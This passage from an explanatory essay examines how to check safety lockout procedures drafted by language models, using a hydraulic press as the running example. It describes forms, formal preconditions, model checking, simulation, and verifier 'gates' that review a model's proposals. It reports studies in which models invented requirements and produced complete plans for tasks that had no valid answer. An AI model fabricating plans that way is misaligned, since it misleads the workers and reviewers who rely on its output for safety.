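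All four models are old, and current ones would very likely write more valid scenarios. Even so, a plant shouldn't let the model that drafted the sheet also write the only list of hazards. A model that left the oil out of the sheet may well leave it out of the list too. People should make their own list at the press and then ask the model what else might belong on it. They would lose a minute on a wrong suggestion, but a good one could prevent a serious hand injury.

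### Rules that leave no room for judgement

The simplest automatic check is a form with required fields. For each energy source on a machine, the author has to enter the device that isolates it, the step that releases any stored energy, and the reading that confirms none is left. The software does not issue the sheet until every field is filled, however fluent the text is. An author in a hurry can still type "N/A", so the software should require a reason and send it to someone who knows the machine.

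A formal description goes further by stating what each step needs and what it changes. These needs and changes are called preconditions and effects. The press takes only a few lines:

```
At the start:  power on, no lock, oil under pressure, ram raised

Shut down      changes: motor stopped
Isolate        needs: motor stopped      changes: power off
Apply lock     needs: power off          changes: lock on
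Release        changes: oil released, ram blocked
Open the line  needs: lock on, oil released, ram blocked
```

A short program can now work through the faulty sheet from the first line, updating its record after every step. After the fitter applies the lock, the record shows that the motor is stopped, the power is off, the lock is on, the oil is under pressure and the ram is raised. Pressing the start button to verify isolation doesn't change the record. The next step is to open the line, which requires the oil pressure to be released and the ram to be blocked. Neither condition is met, so the program stops and reports both.

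The program can succeed where a model judge fails because it only compares two lists of facts and never has to notice that something is missing.

The result depends on the first line and the last. If the engineer had not entered the oil, the program would still reject the sheet because of the raised ram. But once somebody added an instruction to block the ram, the sheet would pass with the accumulator still full. This is worse than having no formal check if the pass convinces people that the sheet is safe.

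Comparing the description with a record made for another purpose gives some protection. The software could search the supplier's parts list for accumulators, springs, capacitors and other parts that store energy, and reject any description that doesn't account for each of them. This could even find the second accumulator behind the guard, which should be on the list because someone had to order it.

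### Searching every sequence

So far the program has followed one sequence of steps, but real jobs sometimes depart from it. Model checking searches all the sequences a system allows to find any that reach a forbidden state. (The "model" here is the formal description of the press, not a language model.) For the press, the forbidden state is an open line with the oil under pressure.

Suppose a revised sheet includes the release step but puts it before isolation. The short program passes this sheet, because the oil is released, the ram is blocked and the lock is on by the time the fitter opens the line. Now add one more possible event to the description: while the power is on, a colleague may start the pump, which puts the oil back under pressure. A model checker would find this sequence:

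1. The fitter releases the oil.
2. The colleague starts the pump.
3. The fitter stops the motor, isolates the press and locks it.
4. The fitter opens the line under pressure.

The checker reports the sequence, so the author can see that release has to come after the lock, as it does in OSHA's six elements.

Each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so a description with six facts has at most 64 states and one with twenty has at most about a million. A computer can easily search that many, but a whole chemical plant would need a much coarser description. The search also covers only events that somebody has entered, so if nobody thinks of the colleague, the checker will miss the bad sequence.

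A simulation also tracks quantities and time. Suppose the steps on the fitter's sheet are to open the bleed valve and wait one minute, and the pressure halves every 30 seconds. Starting from 150 bar, the oil is still at 37.5 bar after a minute and takes three minutes to fall to about 2 bar. A yes-or-no description would have recorded the pressure as released when the valve opened.

Researchers already check sequences of actions this way. Rahmani and colleagues describe one such system, Embodied Agent Interface, which runs a model's plan in a simulated household and uses the result to classify faults as missing, extra or misordered steps. They point out that most everyday procedures have no simulator. Most workshop presses have none either, and a simulator that left out the accumulator would show no pressure as soon as the pump stopped.

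### Who writes the formal version?

Few safety officers can write a formal description, so they might ask a language model for help. In *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 split a standard operating procedure into segments and turn each into small tasks with stated inputs, outputs and dependencies. Ordinary software then checked the result. A planning program tested whether a route led from the start to the end, and other code tested whether each task received its inputs from tasks it depended on.

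These checks can find a step that uses something no earlier step provides, but they can't show that the graph is complete. Garg and colleagues had to use a language model again to compare the graph's starting information and final results with the original SOP.

In their example, a plan for a corn casserole, written in a common business-process format, led from start to finish, but its mixing step mentioned only the corn and left out the crackers, egg, butter and pepper. A planner that only looks for a route through the plan would not detect the omission. If the original recipe had left out the egg, even a perfect translation would leave it out too.

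Results from Chen and colleagues suggest which part of this work to give a model. Models given a simple rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter, turned it into working code almost without error. The same models did much worse when asked to list words that fitted the rule, although GPT-5.1 did almost as well at this as at writing the code when it could reason first. The models also did badly at writing tests for computer programs from a prose description. Their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models had invented requirements.

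By analogy, a model should be good at turning a rule like "every stored energy source needs a release step" into code, but less reliable at working out a full set of checks from the manual for a press.

Chen and colleagues reduced the false rejections by discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. The rate fell from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. For the weakest model, 43% of the remaining sets were vacuous, and they passed the filter because tests that check nothing cannot reject a correct program.

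A plant can test each new checking rule on two procedure sheets. The rule should accept a sheet that people have tested at the machine and reject a copy of that sheet with the release step removed.

### Keeping the final decision away from the model

In some recent systems, the language model only proposes text or plans, and other software or a person decides what to release. In the assembly-manual system from D'Souza and colleagues, for example, ordinary code works out the order of steps from the engineering records by repeatedly picking a part whose predecessors are all in place. If several parts qualify at once, the code flags the choice for the human reviewer, and if the records contradict each other, it reports that no valid order exists. The language model can't rearrange the steps because it receives them one at a time.

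This makes the order as good as the engineering records, which is a real advantage over asking a model to sort the steps. In StepBench, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the reference order of only 63.0% of shuffled procedures, and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. (Some of the other orders may also have worked.)

D'Souza and colleagues have shown only that the system runs. Their six-part demonstration used a product description built into the software, so it did not test whether the system can read a real CAD file correctly. The system also doesn't check whether one part physically blocks another. A failure of the automated review doesn't stop the run. The system records it as a flag, and the person who clears the flags is the final safeguard.

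*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) applies a stricter design to connecting sensors when engineers bring a machine into service. For each task, the system has to determine from a written requirement which quantity a sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. A reversed sign can make a controller push the machine further from its target.

A small language model could propose an answer, but a separate program, the gate, released it only if fixed rules could derive both facts from the text. When a fact was missing, the system could ask the user one question and add the answer to the text.

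İşcan tested this on 144 tasks, of which 48 had no valid answer because the requirement was incomplete or contradictory. The system passed 22 of those 48 to the language model, which invented a complete plan for 21. The gate rejected all 21. None of the 83 plans it released was wrong, but with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as 3.5%. In later tests, one of 146 released plans was wrong.

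These results support using the gate but give little reason to use the language model. When İşcan replaced the model's proposals with blanks, the system released the same 83 plans, so the model had only added a risk that the gate then removed.

The successes also depended heavily on the user's answers. The gate could find both facts in the original text for only 13 of the 96 answerable tasks. For most of the others, it needed an answer from a simulated user who was always right. When İşcan tried wrong answers, the gate released a wrong plan in 169 of 431 cases (39%). It could reject a wrong answer only if the requirement contradicted that answer.

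A gate for lockout sheets would have the same weakness. If asked whether the press stores energy after shutdown, a supervisor who has never heard of the accumulator would answer no, and the software would release the sheet without the step even though every rule worked as intended. The gate should instead require information that a person can get only by inspecting the press, such as the tag number of each pressure vessel and a gauge reading taken after the motor has stopped.
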